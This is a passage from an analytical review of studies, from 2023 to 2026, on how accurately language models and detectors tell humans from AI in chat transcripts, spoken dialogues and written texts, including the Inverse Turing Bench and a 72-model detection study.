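GPT-4o gave higher confidence ratings when it was right, so its ratings could help correct the lean. The ELIZA games may account for much of this, because an obvious case makes a judge both confident and correct. GPT-4o was also less accurate on longer transcripts, even though more text might offer more evidence. Interrogators could stop early and may have done so when the witness was obviously a machine, in which case the longer transcripts would tend to involve harder witnesses. The published analysis doesn't separate these explanations.

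### Other models lean in other directions

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a different kind of material, spoken conversations, and found that the direction of the lean depends on the model. A single correction may therefore not work for all of them.

They recorded 28 people talking to nine speech-to-speech systems, which answer speech with speech, and matched these with recordings of two people talking. They added "pseudo-human" dialogues, in which text-to-speech software read out scripts adapted from human conversations or written by GPT-4o. On a website, 397 people listened to dialogues and made 2,968 judgments about whether one speaker was a human or a machine. Nine AI models that accept audio then judged a test set of 430 dialogues.

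The human judges were right 73% of the time. The AI judges averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Subtracting the training dialogues from the whole collection leaves 142 human dialogues and 288 machine dialogues in the test set, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67% and beaten all nine models. With this mix, a score of 45% doesn't by itself show that a judge tended to mistake humans for machines and machines for humans.

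The following table pools the two kinds of machine dialogue and gives d′ and c, calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues report. A positive c again indicates a lean towards "human".

| Judge | Human dialogues right | Machine dialogues right | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 74% | 73% | 1.17 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 65% | 63% | 0.59 | −0.10 |
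| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 79% | 57% | −0.41 | −1.01 |
| Voxtral Mini | 51% | 45% | 47% | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 68% | 36% | 47% | 0.11 | +0.40 |
| Gemma 3n | 46% | 42% | 44% | −0.28 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 78% | 24% | 42% | 0.06 | +0.75 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 14% | 41% | 0.72 | +1.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 77% | 18% | 38% | −0.15 | +0.83 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 82% | 14% | 36% | −0.18 | +0.99 |

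Five of the nine models leaned clearly towards "human", SeaLLMs-Audio leaned as clearly towards "machine", and the other three had little or no lean. SeaLLMs-Audio had the second-highest overall accuracy among the models only because most of the dialogues were machine-made. It labelled a higher proportion of real people than of machines as machines, so its verdicts were somewhat reversed as well as biased.

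The audio version of GPT-4o came seventh of the nine on accuracy but had the highest d′ of any model, though its lead over Gemini is within sampling error. Its results resemble those of GPT-4o on the students' transcripts, where a strong lean towards "human" also hid moderate sensitivity. The two experiments used different material and different versions of the model, which suggests that the lean comes from GPT-4o rather than from one set of transcripts.

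GPT-4o Audio recognised 27% of the speech-to-speech dialogues as machine-made, but only one of the 144 pseudo-human dialogues. Many of the pseudo-human dialogues had scripts close to real conversations, so a judge that mostly attended to the words would find little wrong with them. When Li and colleagues analysed what listeners noticed, they found that the systems' words were close to human level, but that their rhythm, emotional expression and over-agreeable manner gave them away. Several of the AI judges may have failed because they detected those features poorly, a problem that doesn't arise with written transcripts.

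Training made Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the weakest judges in the table, much more accurate. Li and colleagues first taught it to predict human ratings on 18 features, such as rhythm, stress and excessive agreement. A simple linear classifier then combined the 18 scores into a verdict. This version correctly judged 95% of human dialogues, 97% of speech-to-speech dialogues and 93% of pseudo-human dialogues, even though the training set included none of that last kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels worked much less well, and the resulting model identified only 10% of the pseudo-human dialogues. The recordings therefore contained enough evidence for accurate verdicts, and the same base model could use it once it had learned which features to weigh.

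### Models that take part in the conversation

The judges so far only read or listened to finished conversations, which leaves open whether a model would do better if it could ask its own questions. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Afterwards, every participant, human or AI, had to say which of the others were human.

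People were 72.1% accurate and the AI participants 46.9%. The AI participants named too many others as human, even though fairly simple cues were available. AI messages were on average more than three times as long as human ones, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Taking part in the conversation evidently didn't make these models good judges. But all four were small, openly available models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the result about how GPT-4o or a stronger model would do as a live interrogator.

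The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which puts guessing at 12.5%. By that rule, 46.9% would be a good score. But the human participants' other results fit a different rule, which scores each verdict on a participant separately. Half of those they named as human were human, and they found 65.8% of the humans. With an accuracy of 72.1%, this implies that about 28% of the participants they judged were human. In that case, a participant who never named anyone as human would also have scored 72.1%. The study supports the finding that small models lean towards "human" in group chats, but we can't tell from its accuracy figures how well anyone separated people from machines.

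### Forcing a choice

A judge can lean towards "human" only when it is allowed to call every witness human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen describe the format in which an interrogator talks to a single witness as a simplified version of the Turing test. In the three-party version, the interrogator talks to one human and one AI and has to say which is which, so a general tendency to answer "human" does not affect accuracy.

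A rough conversion from single items to pairs suggests that GPT-4o, with a d′ of 0.73, would pick the human about 70% of the time when shown one human and one AI transcript side by side. The displaced judges would do so about 69% of the time. Both predictions include ELIZA and assume equal spread, so GPT-4o's is probably too high for modern witnesses.

Asking a judge to pick the human from a pair cannot help when the judge finds the AI witness more human than real people. GPT-4o called TIKTOK human slightly more often than it did the students, so it would probably do no better than guessing if it had to choose between them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used the paired format with much newer judges, and persona prompts still lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 considerably.

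## Many generations on one test: the Inverse Turing Bench, 2026

The Inverse Turing Bench, which Hager and colleagues released in June 2026, tests old and new models on the same items. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had read different transcripts, with different witnesses, so comparing their scores couldn't show how much the judges had changed. Each item in the new test is a pair of transcripts, one of a person talking to another person and one of a person talking to an AI. The judge has to pick the conversation with the human witness. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 39.9% of the pairs, GPT-4 on 48.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 77.9%.

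### The games behind the pairs

The transcripts come from the three-party Turing test that Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, the interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The median game had eight messages. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness.

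The six AI witnesses were GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt, GPT-4o without one, and ELIZA, which was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models were told only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Both prompts also included the same kind of background information, such as the rules of the game and recent news.

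Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The benchmark uses the same 557 pairs that Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) had used five months earlier in *HAL*, a paper on making models sound more human. Hasan and colleagues dropped every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, because they considered such conversations either obvious or uninformative. This barely changed the difficulty for the human interrogators, who were right in 53.2% of all the analysed games and 54.6% of those in the benchmark.

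| AI witness | Pairs in the benchmark | Interrogators chose it as the human (all 1,023 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 135 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 136 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 75 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 70 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 61 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 80 | 21% |

In their prompt, Hager and colleagues told each judge that exactly one of the two witnesses was human and to ignore what the interrogator said. They warned that the AI was highly advanced and that the differences might be subtle. The judge had to reply "A" or "B", with no written reasoning. The prompt didn't mention that some AI witnesses were playing a character.

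### What a choice between two transcripts removes

A judge that has to choose between two witnesses can't call both of them human, so a bias toward answering "human", like GPT-4o's, doesn't affect its score. But a judge that finds AI witnesses more human than people will still score below 50%.

A judge can still favour a position, for example by choosing "A" whenever it is unsure. The human was in transcript A in 274 pairs and in transcript B in 283, so always answering "A" would score 49.2% and always answering "B" 50.8%. Position bias therefore pulls a score towards 50% and cannot explain a score of 40%.

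### From GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

With 557 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.1 percentage points. The right-hand column below, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many standard errors each judge's score is from chance.

| Judge | Accuracy | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% | −4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | −0.8 |
| People (the live interrogators) | 54.6% | +2.2 |
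| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | +12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | +13.2 |
| GPTZero | 89.4% | +18.6 |

GPTZero is a commercial detector built to recognise AI-written text, unlike the general-purpose models in the table. GPT-5.5 scored higher than two earlier models in its series, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

GPT-4 was right on 47 more pairs than GPT-3.5, a lead of 8.4 points. Its five-point lead in 2024 was too small to be conclusive, but this one is statistically significant however often the two models agreed. Even if they were never right on the same pair, the least favourable case for GPT-4 because it maximises the number of disagreements, McNemar's test would give p = 0.034. They almost certainly shared some correct answers, which would make the evidence stronger.

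The more capable of these two models was the better judge, but neither beat chance. GPT-4's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, while GPT-3.5's was reliably below it. This difference is easy to miss in Hager and colleagues' results because they report one-sided p-values, which test only for accuracy above 50%. On such a test, GPT-3.5's p-value would be close to 1 and GPT-4's about 0.8, so both models simply appear to have failed to beat chance. A two-sided test gives p = 0.42 for GPT-4 and about two in a million for GPT-3.5. The pairs aren't fully independent, since the same people played several games and half the AI witnesses shared one persona, but GPT-3.5's gap of 4.8 standard errors below 50% is large enough to allow for that.

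GPT-3.5's verdicts still tracked a real difference between people and AIs, but in reverse, as they had in 2024. The games, witnesses and format were all new, so the earlier reversal was not peculiar to one set of transcripts.

GPT-4's 48.3% is harder to interpret. It could mean that GPT-4 could not distinguish the witnesses, or that it kept choosing the same position. It could also be an average of good judgments about some witnesses and reversed judgments about others, as it was for people.

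By 2026, the strongest general models scored far above chance and more than 20 points higher than the human interrogators. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the interrogators could ask their own questions but had to run two conversations at once and make their decision when time ran out.

The prompt allowed no written reasoning, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer immediately, but newer models can reason before they write the reply. Some of the improvement between old and new models may come from this extra reasoning rather than from a better sense of how people and machines write.

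### Recent models that still failed

Newer models did not always do better. Hager and colleagues found that small recent models scored near or below chance, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at its maximum reasoning effort than with less.

Hasan and colleagues found a similar spread of scores among OpenAI models on the same 557 pairs. Their prompt asked for three to five reasons along with the verdict, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the benchmark's. The last column of this table comes from a second experiment, in which the models rated one transcript at a time.

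| Model | Verdicts on pairs | Ratings combined by a classifier (single transcripts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.7% | 70.6% |

The two GPT-OSS models, whose parameters OpenAI has published, are much newer than GPT-3.5 and much better at mathematics and programming, but their judgments were just as badly reversed. GPT-OSS-120B scored more than four standard errors below chance even at high reasoning effort. Reasoning for longer doesn't help a judge that starts from the wrong idea of how people write, and may give it more reasons for the wrong answer. The same thing may also have happened to Sonnet 4.6, though a single comparison can't establish it.

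In the second experiment, Hasan and colleagues gave each model 32 statements about the witness, such as that it kept its replies short, and had the model rate how well each one fit. They derived the statements from the reasons GPT-5 had given for its verdicts. A simple classifier then learned from transcripts with known answers how much weight to give each rating.

All six models became useful this way. GPT-OSS-20B went from 38.7% to 70.6%, which understates its gain because single transcripts are harder to judge than pairs. If a judge's scores are equally spread for both kinds of transcript and it doesn't favor either answer, 70.6% on single transcripts corresponds to about 78% on pairs, which is Opus 4.6's score. GPT-5's 77.5% corresponds to about 86%.

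This is strong evidence that the weaker models detected relevant features of the transcripts but drew the wrong inferences from them. Laubrock found much the same pattern inside openly available models. But half the AI witnesses shared a persona, and the classifier, unlike any zero-shot judge, had seen labelled examples of it during training. Some of the classifier's accuracy must come from having learned to recognise that persona.

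### What a persona does to the strongest judges

The best models score very differently on AI witnesses with a persona and those without one, which their overall scores don't show. The published percentages imply that ELIZA is counted among the witnesses without a persona, giving 286 pairs without a persona and 271 with one. The d′ values are again calculated from the accuracies.

| Judge | Accuracy without persona | Accuracy with persona | d′ without persona | d′ with persona |
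|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% | 2.44 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| People (the live interrogators) | 68.5% | 39.9% | 0.68 | −0.36 |

Opus 4.6 made 123 mistakes on the whole benchmark, 111 of them on pairs in which the AI witness played a persona. It judged about 59% of those pairs correctly, which is only slightly better than guessing, and about 96% of the rest. Its overall score of 77.9% therefore depends heavily on the share of persona pairs, which is about half in this benchmark.

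Some of this gap isn't due to the persona, because the witnesses without one include ELIZA and GPT-4o, which were never given one. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4.5 and Llama with the persona and without it. The benchmark has 145 pairs in which one of these two models played without the persona. Opus 4.6 made 12 mistakes on all 286 pairs without a persona, so even if all 12 were among these 145, it was right on at least 92% of them. The persona therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 33 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 29.

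Other explanations for a drop of this size are weak. Jones and Bergen assigned the AI witnesses to interrogators at random, and the human witnesses came from the same pool in both conditions. The models had similar background information in both prompts. The persona added a character and a way of writing, so the judges must have been relying on cues that these can change.

Two kinds of cue fit this description. One is informality, including slang, short replies and careless typing. The other is plausibility, or whether the witness seems like a particular person with ordinary interests and gaps in their knowledge. A language model told only to seem human tends to be too polished and helpful, which a good judge easily notices. The persona prompt includes instructions for avoiding this.

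In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's article about the Turing test study, Bergen says that he thinks models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. This would explain why Opus 4.6 so easily caught GPT-4.5 when the witness had no persona and had to work out for itself what would look human.

Most of the conversations also gave a judge little other evidence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did.

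The weights in Hasan and colleagues' classifier offer some support for the informality explanation. Brief, casual replies with small mistakes counted towards "human", while slang and playful humour counted slightly towards "AI" after adjusting for the other traits. An untrained judge would probably treat all of these as signs of a person, as GPT-4o seemed to in 2025. The classifier could learn from labelled examples that some kinds of informality were more typical of the persona than of real people. But individual weights are hard to interpret when traits overlap this much, and this evidence doesn't separate informality from plausibility. To separate them, researchers would have to rewrite the transcripts so that people and AIs typed in the same style, then run the judges again.

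The persona also affected people and models differently. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 stayed above chance on the persona pairs, by 3.0 and 2.5 standard errors. The human interrogators scored well below chance, choosing the AI over the real person most of the time. This may reflect how Jones and Bergen selected the persona. They tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that worked best against human interrogators. Nobody had tuned the persona to fool Opus 4.6, and one chosen for that purpose might well push a strong model below 50% too.

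More time didn't help people either. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and almost three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators identified the human in 41% of games against GPT-5 with the persona and 44% against Llama. The persona still worked in longer conversations and with a model it had not been selected for.

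### GPTZero fails on a different witness

GPTZero was weakest on ELIZA, the witness that people and language models usually find easiest to identify. People wrote both ELIZA's templates and the messages it borrows phrases from, so its sentences are mostly human writing, even though its replies often make little sense in the conversation. They therefore contain little of the statistical evidence that a detector uses to identify a language model. Opus 4.6 instead had trouble with the persona, whose conversation made sense and whose style looked human.

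GPTZero did much better than the language models on the persona pairs. It got 59 of the 557 pairs wrong. Even if all 59 were persona pairs, it would have judged 78% of the persona pairs correctly, compared with 59% for Opus 4.6. Some of its mistakes were on ELIZA, so the true figure must be higher.

The persona therefore left plenty of evidence in the text, but not the kind that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were using. Hager and colleagues similarly argue that statistical detection ignores meaning, while judges that rely on meaning are vulnerable to personas. Because the two kinds of judge make such different mistakes, combining them should work better than using either alone. One simple way to try this would be to have a language model rule out witnesses that talk nonsense and let GPTZero decide the rest.

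### Judges newer than their witnesses

Every judge reads the same transcripts, but part of the gap between old and new judges may come from familiarity with the witnesses' writing rather than from general capability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are older than GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, so they had to judge models whose writing they could not have seen in training. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, after text from those models and discussions of how to recognise it had become common online. Jones and Bergen had also published the preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in March 2025.

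The newest models may even have seen the transcripts, which are public, as is the rest of the experimental data. They probably didn't just remember the answers, because then they should have done well on the persona pairs too. It is harder to rule out that they were familiar with the witness models' usual style. That familiarity would help most when a witness writes in its usual style and least when a persona hides it, which matches the results.

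Being newer than the witnesses is not enough to make a model an accurate judge. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and the two GPT-OSS models after GPT-4.5, and none of them did much better than chance when Hasan and colleagues asked for a verdict. This is only partial evidence, because a model's training data ends some months before its release, so these models may have seen little of GPT-4.5's writing.

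A better way to separate age from ability is to have every model judge texts from both older and newer models. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. They had 15 models from three generations write 1,000 texts each, then had every model judge all of them along with 1,000 human texts. In averages of the published accuracies, the oldest judges scored 51.5% on texts from their own generation (2023 and early 2024) and 52.6% on texts from 2026, which suggests that unfamiliar writing was not their main obstacle. The 2026 judges averaged 94.6% on the oldest texts and 91.5% on texts from their own generation.

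In that experiment, the judge's own generation mattered far more than whether it was newer than the writer. This makes it less likely that familiarity explains most of the improvement on the Inverse Turing Bench. But the passages were ordinary prose of a few hundred words, written by models that weren't trying to pass as a particular person. It is still unknown how well a 2026 judge would do against a 2026 model playing a well-chosen character in a chat.

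The benchmark could help answer this if it included newer witnesses, but at present it accepts only new judges. The dataset page, roc-hci's *Turing Test Judge Benchmark*, explains how anyone can run a model on the pairs and submit its answers to a public leaderboard. The recommended file format leaves out the answer, but this offers limited protection because anyone can look up the same two transcripts in the public data from the original experiment. The more often those conversations end up in training data, the harder it will be to tell whether a higher score comes from a better judge.

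## Was this passage written by a machine? Model verdicts from 2023 to 2026

Teachers, editors and prize juries usually have to judge whether a person wrote something from a single essay, article or story, rather than from a conversation. When researchers gave this task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-3.5 missed most of the machine-written text, and GPT-4 labelled almost everything in the main test set as AI, including real journalism. By November 2026, the strongest models caught at least 97% of texts machines had written from scratch and rarely mistook human writing for AI.

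### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on news articles, 2023

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2023) took most of its texts from TuringBench, a public collection of news articles. The human articles come from CNN and The Washington Post. The others were written by nineteen language models older than ChatGPT, ranging from 82 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). GPT-3.5 judged the test portion, around 2,000 articles. GPT-4 judged only the first 500, because OpenAI limited how many requests users could send.

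Bhattacharjee and Liu used a one-line prompt to ask whether an AI or a human had written the text. They had first tried a more structured prompt with three permitted answers, but GPT-3.5 did not follow the instructions and misjudged texts it had previously got right. They sorted its free-form replies into "human", "AI" and "unclear". They also had ChatGPT write about 2,000 new articles from headlines in the same news sources.

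| Who wrote the articles | GPT-3.5 answered "AI" | GPT-4 answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists (TuringBench) | about 4% | over 95% |
| GPT-1 | about 90% | 97–100% |
| Transformer-XL, XLM, two XLNet models and the smallest GROVER | about 75% | 97–100% |
| Most of the other 13 models in TuringBench | under 50% | 97–100% |
| ChatGPT | 2 of 2,000 articles | about 38% |

GPT-3.5's mistakes on TuringBench came mostly from a lean towards "human". Even when it caught only about half of a model's articles, it did better than guessing, because it answered "AI" for only 4% of the human articles. Bhattacharjee and Liu point out that flipping its verdicts on that model's articles would gain little. Counting "unclear" as not AI, flagging 50% of AI texts and 4% of human ones gives a d′ (sensitivity) of about 1.75 and a c (bias, here towards "human") of about +0.88. On GPT-1's articles, d′ was about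 3.0.

GPT-3.5 missed more machine-written articles as the models that wrote them got larger, both among the GROVER models and among the GPT models up to GPT-2. GPT-3 did not fit this pattern, but Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect a fault in the GPT-3 part of the collection, because a trained classifier also gave odd results on it.

GPT-3.5 failed to distinguish ChatGPT's articles from real journalism. It answered "AI" less often for ChatGPT's articles than for the journalists', which makes d′ about −1.3. But it gave uncertain answers for nearly half of ChatGPT's articles and rarely for the journalists', so those answers may have contained some information about who wrote the text, even though its definite verdicts did not.

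On TuringBench, GPT-4 seemed extremely biased towards answering "AI". Its accuracy on an even mix of human and AI articles would have been below 52.5%. But when Bhattacharjee and Liu tested it on human texts from other sources, it was almost perfect on New York Times articles and film reviews, and very good on tweets. They suspect that it was reacting to stray characters in the TuringBench articles, probably left over from data collection. If so, its 97–100% accuracy on the AI articles is poor evidence of skill, because the same characters could have caused those verdicts too.

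Whether GPT-4's verdicts on ChatGPT's articles were reversed depends on the human texts used for comparison. GPT-4 flagged 38% of ChatGPT's articles as machine-written and over 95% of the human journalism in TuringBench, which gives a d′ below −1.9. If it flagged 1% of the New York Times articles, the same 38% would give a d′ of about +2.0.

Bhattacharjee and Liu conclude that GPT-3.5 was the more reliable judge, which is true for TuringBench, where GPT-4's verdicts were useless. On cleaner text, GPT-4 recognised human writing very well and identified over a third of ChatGPT's articles, while GPT-3.5 identified almost none. GPT-4, the more capable model, was probably the better judge of clean text, but noise in the data reduced its accuracy much more than GPT-3.5's.

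They also conclude that GPT-4 was getting worse over time, citing a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of how the two models' behaviour changed during 2023. Their own experiment can't show this, because they tested only one version of each model.

### Seventy-two models and one prompt, 2026

The most extensive later evidence comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave 72 models from 13 companies and laboratories the same zero-shot prompt. The oldest came out in July 2024, so the set does not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

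The study is a preprint dated 24 November 2026. One author works for Pangram Labs, which gave the researchers free credits and whose commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, is the main point of comparison. Another works for Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models. Pangram Labs has little to gain from a finding that general-purpose models match its product, but the connection matters more in a later check that uses Pangram's verdicts in place of known authorship.

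The prompt contains two questions about each document: who wrote the prose, meaning the wording, and who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues define the ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and how they are organised. The model has to list its evidence with quotations, weigh it and name the deciding factor. It then estimates the AI share of the prose and of the ideas, each from 0 to 1. A share of at least 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI".

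With two possible sources for each, there are four types of document:

| Ideas | Prose | Sample for all 72 models | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 229 | 11,689 |
| AI | AI | 287 | 16,149 |
| Human | AI | 294 | 8,539 |
| AI | Human | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 860 | 36,427 |

For documents with human ideas and AI prose, a model wrote up, rewrote or polished something a person had thought of. For the fourth type, people retold short stories devised by a model in their own words. The documents come from 24 public datasets and include essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and academic writing. All 72 models judged the sample of 860, but only ten judged the full collection. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, judged only the sample because of the cost.

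Desai and colleagues count a document as correct only if the model gets both labels right, and they give the four document types equal weight in the overall score. Tossing a coin for each label would score 25%, and so would answering "human" every time. Because the types have equal weight, each of the 50 retold stories counts for half a percentage point, compared with about a tenth of a point for each fully human document in the sample.

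### From 27% to 91%

| Model | Released | Both labels right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 91% |

GPT-4o did barely better than chance, averaging 55% on prose and 54% on ideas, where guessing would score 50%. Some models from the same year seem to have called almost everything human. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, scored 34.5% on prose and 60.5% on ideas, close to the 32% and 61% that a judge would score on the sample of 860 documents by always answering "human". GPT-4o also leaned towards "human" when it read students' chat transcripts.

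The four types of document contributed unequally to the rise from GPT-5.2 to Fable 5.2. The published totals are enough to estimate GPT-5.2's score on each type, assuming it recognised nearly all the fully human documents, as other models of its generation did.

| Type of document | GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | about 99% | 100% | under 1 |
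| AI ideas, AI prose | about 80% | 86% | 2 |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 33% | 81% | 12 |
| AI ideas, human prose | about 22% | 98% | 19 |

More than half of the 33-point rise therefore comes from 50 short stories, all from one dataset that members of the same research group built. The improvement on those stories, from about 11 correct to 49, is far larger than chance could explain. But it measures whether a judge can spot a machine-generated plot in a story that a person worded, which few people mean by AI detection. GPT-5.2 already did fairly well on documents that came entirely from a person or entirely from a machine.

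The 50 stories can also create large gaps between models that otherwise perform alike. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73.5%, but on a simple count of the 860 documents they scored 84.5% and 83.7%. Opus recognised the AI ideas in 32 of the retold stories and Argon in 15. That difference of 17 stories is worth 8.5 points, slightly more than the 7.5-point gap between their scores, because Argon did slightly better than Opus on the other documents.

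### How often do model judges accuse human writers?

For a teacher or an editor, wrongly accusing someone is usually worse than missing a machine-written text. Desai and colleagues measured false-positive rates on 9,687 English prose documents that they were confident people had written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten, or 0.10%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model with public parameters, flagged 2.15%.

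These counts are too small to rank the best judges. A judge that made no errors in 9,687 documents could have a true error rate of up to about 0.04%, and one that made a single error could have a rate of up to about 0.06%.

The English documents appear to include 657 essays by people learning English. Desai and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Liang and co-workers that found earlier detectors were biased against non-native writers. Even if all of Opus 5.5's or Sol's false positives were among these essays, either model's false positive rate on them would be only about 1.5%.

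Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 supposedly human documents, mainly because they suspected machine translation in non-English texts. Both models did worse on these documents. Comparing the error counts with and without them suggests that Sol flagged about 5%, Opus 5.5 between 3% and 4%, and Pangram less than 1%. Some of those flags may be correct if the texts were machine-translated. The low false-positive rates therefore apply to English and are weak evidence of how often human writing in other languages would be flagged.

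The next table shows verdicts on prose from the full collection, including those 2,002 documents. Its d′ and c values are calculated from the published accuracies for fully human and fully AI texts. The last column gives verdicts on the stories that people retold from AI-generated ideas.

| Judge | AI texts called AI (H) | Human texts called AI (F) | d′ | c | Retold stories called AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
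| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.1% | 4.9 | +0.6 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.3% | 4.7 | +0.4 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 4.7 | +0.1 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 1.0% | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 3.2% | 3.4 | +0.2 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.5% | 3.1% | 3.1 | +0.3 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 91.1% | 18.2% | 2.3 | −0.2 | 98% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 56.0% | 4.2% | 1.9 | +0.8 | 42% |

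The three strongest models have high sensitivity and only small leans. The smaller, cheaper models below them are all from 2026, and some would be unsafe to use on students' work. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called nearly a fifth of fully human texts AI. It also attributed the prose of 49 of the 50 retold stories to a machine, although people had written every sentence. The usual false-positive rate excludes such errors because it covers only texts whose ideas and prose are both human. A student who gets ideas from a chatbot but writes the essay alone is in the same position as the people who retold the stories.

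### The comparison with Pangram

Pangram 4.1 is a trained detector, like GPTZero. Desai and colleagues scored it on three types of document, where it averaged 98% on prose in the full collection, compared with 98–99% for Sol, Opus 5.5 and Carbon. Pangram caught slightly fewer AI texts than they did and wrongly flagged slightly fewer human ones. The evidence supports calling all four equal on these texts.

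The researchers did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, because the datasets and the detector define AI editing differently. The datasets label a person's text as AI prose after any editing by a model, and in one dataset the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. The comparison therefore leaves out the type of document on which the general-purpose models made most of their mistakes about prose.

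Desai and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation by Fein, published in September 2026 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. It found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors at recognising AI prose. According to its title, the test was adversarial and used private writing samples, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The result supports the comparison with Pangram, but Desai and colleagues give no figures from it.

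A general-purpose model can also be cheaper than Pangram. Desai and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,000 documents at $27 for Sol and $376 for Pangram at standard prices. Fable 5.2, the most accurate judge, cost about $195 per 1,000 documents in their own runs.

Both kinds of judge may do worse when a writer is trying to avoid detection. Epoch AI gave three language models five passages by each of 99 writers, all written before ChatGPT, and asked the models to imitate each writer's style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the trained detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text but an average of 13% of the imitations. They missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations of scientific writing. Pangram, tested in a version older than 4.1, missed 10% of the imitations overall.

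These 297 imitations make up only 1.8% of the fully AI texts in the full collection of 36,427 documents. A judge could miss all of them and still score 98% on fully AI texts, so the high pooled scores don't show that the best models have overcome this problem. Persona prompts had a similar purpose on the Inverse Turing Bench and greatly lowered the accuracy of strong models on conversation transcripts.

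### Does general capability explain the improvement?

Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between that score and the share of documents with both labels right. A linear fit on ECI score therefore accounts for about 88% of the variation in accuracy between models. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.90 to 0.96 if the models are treated as independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of them are closely related.

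Fable 5.2, the best judge, also led another general ranking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model passed Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026.

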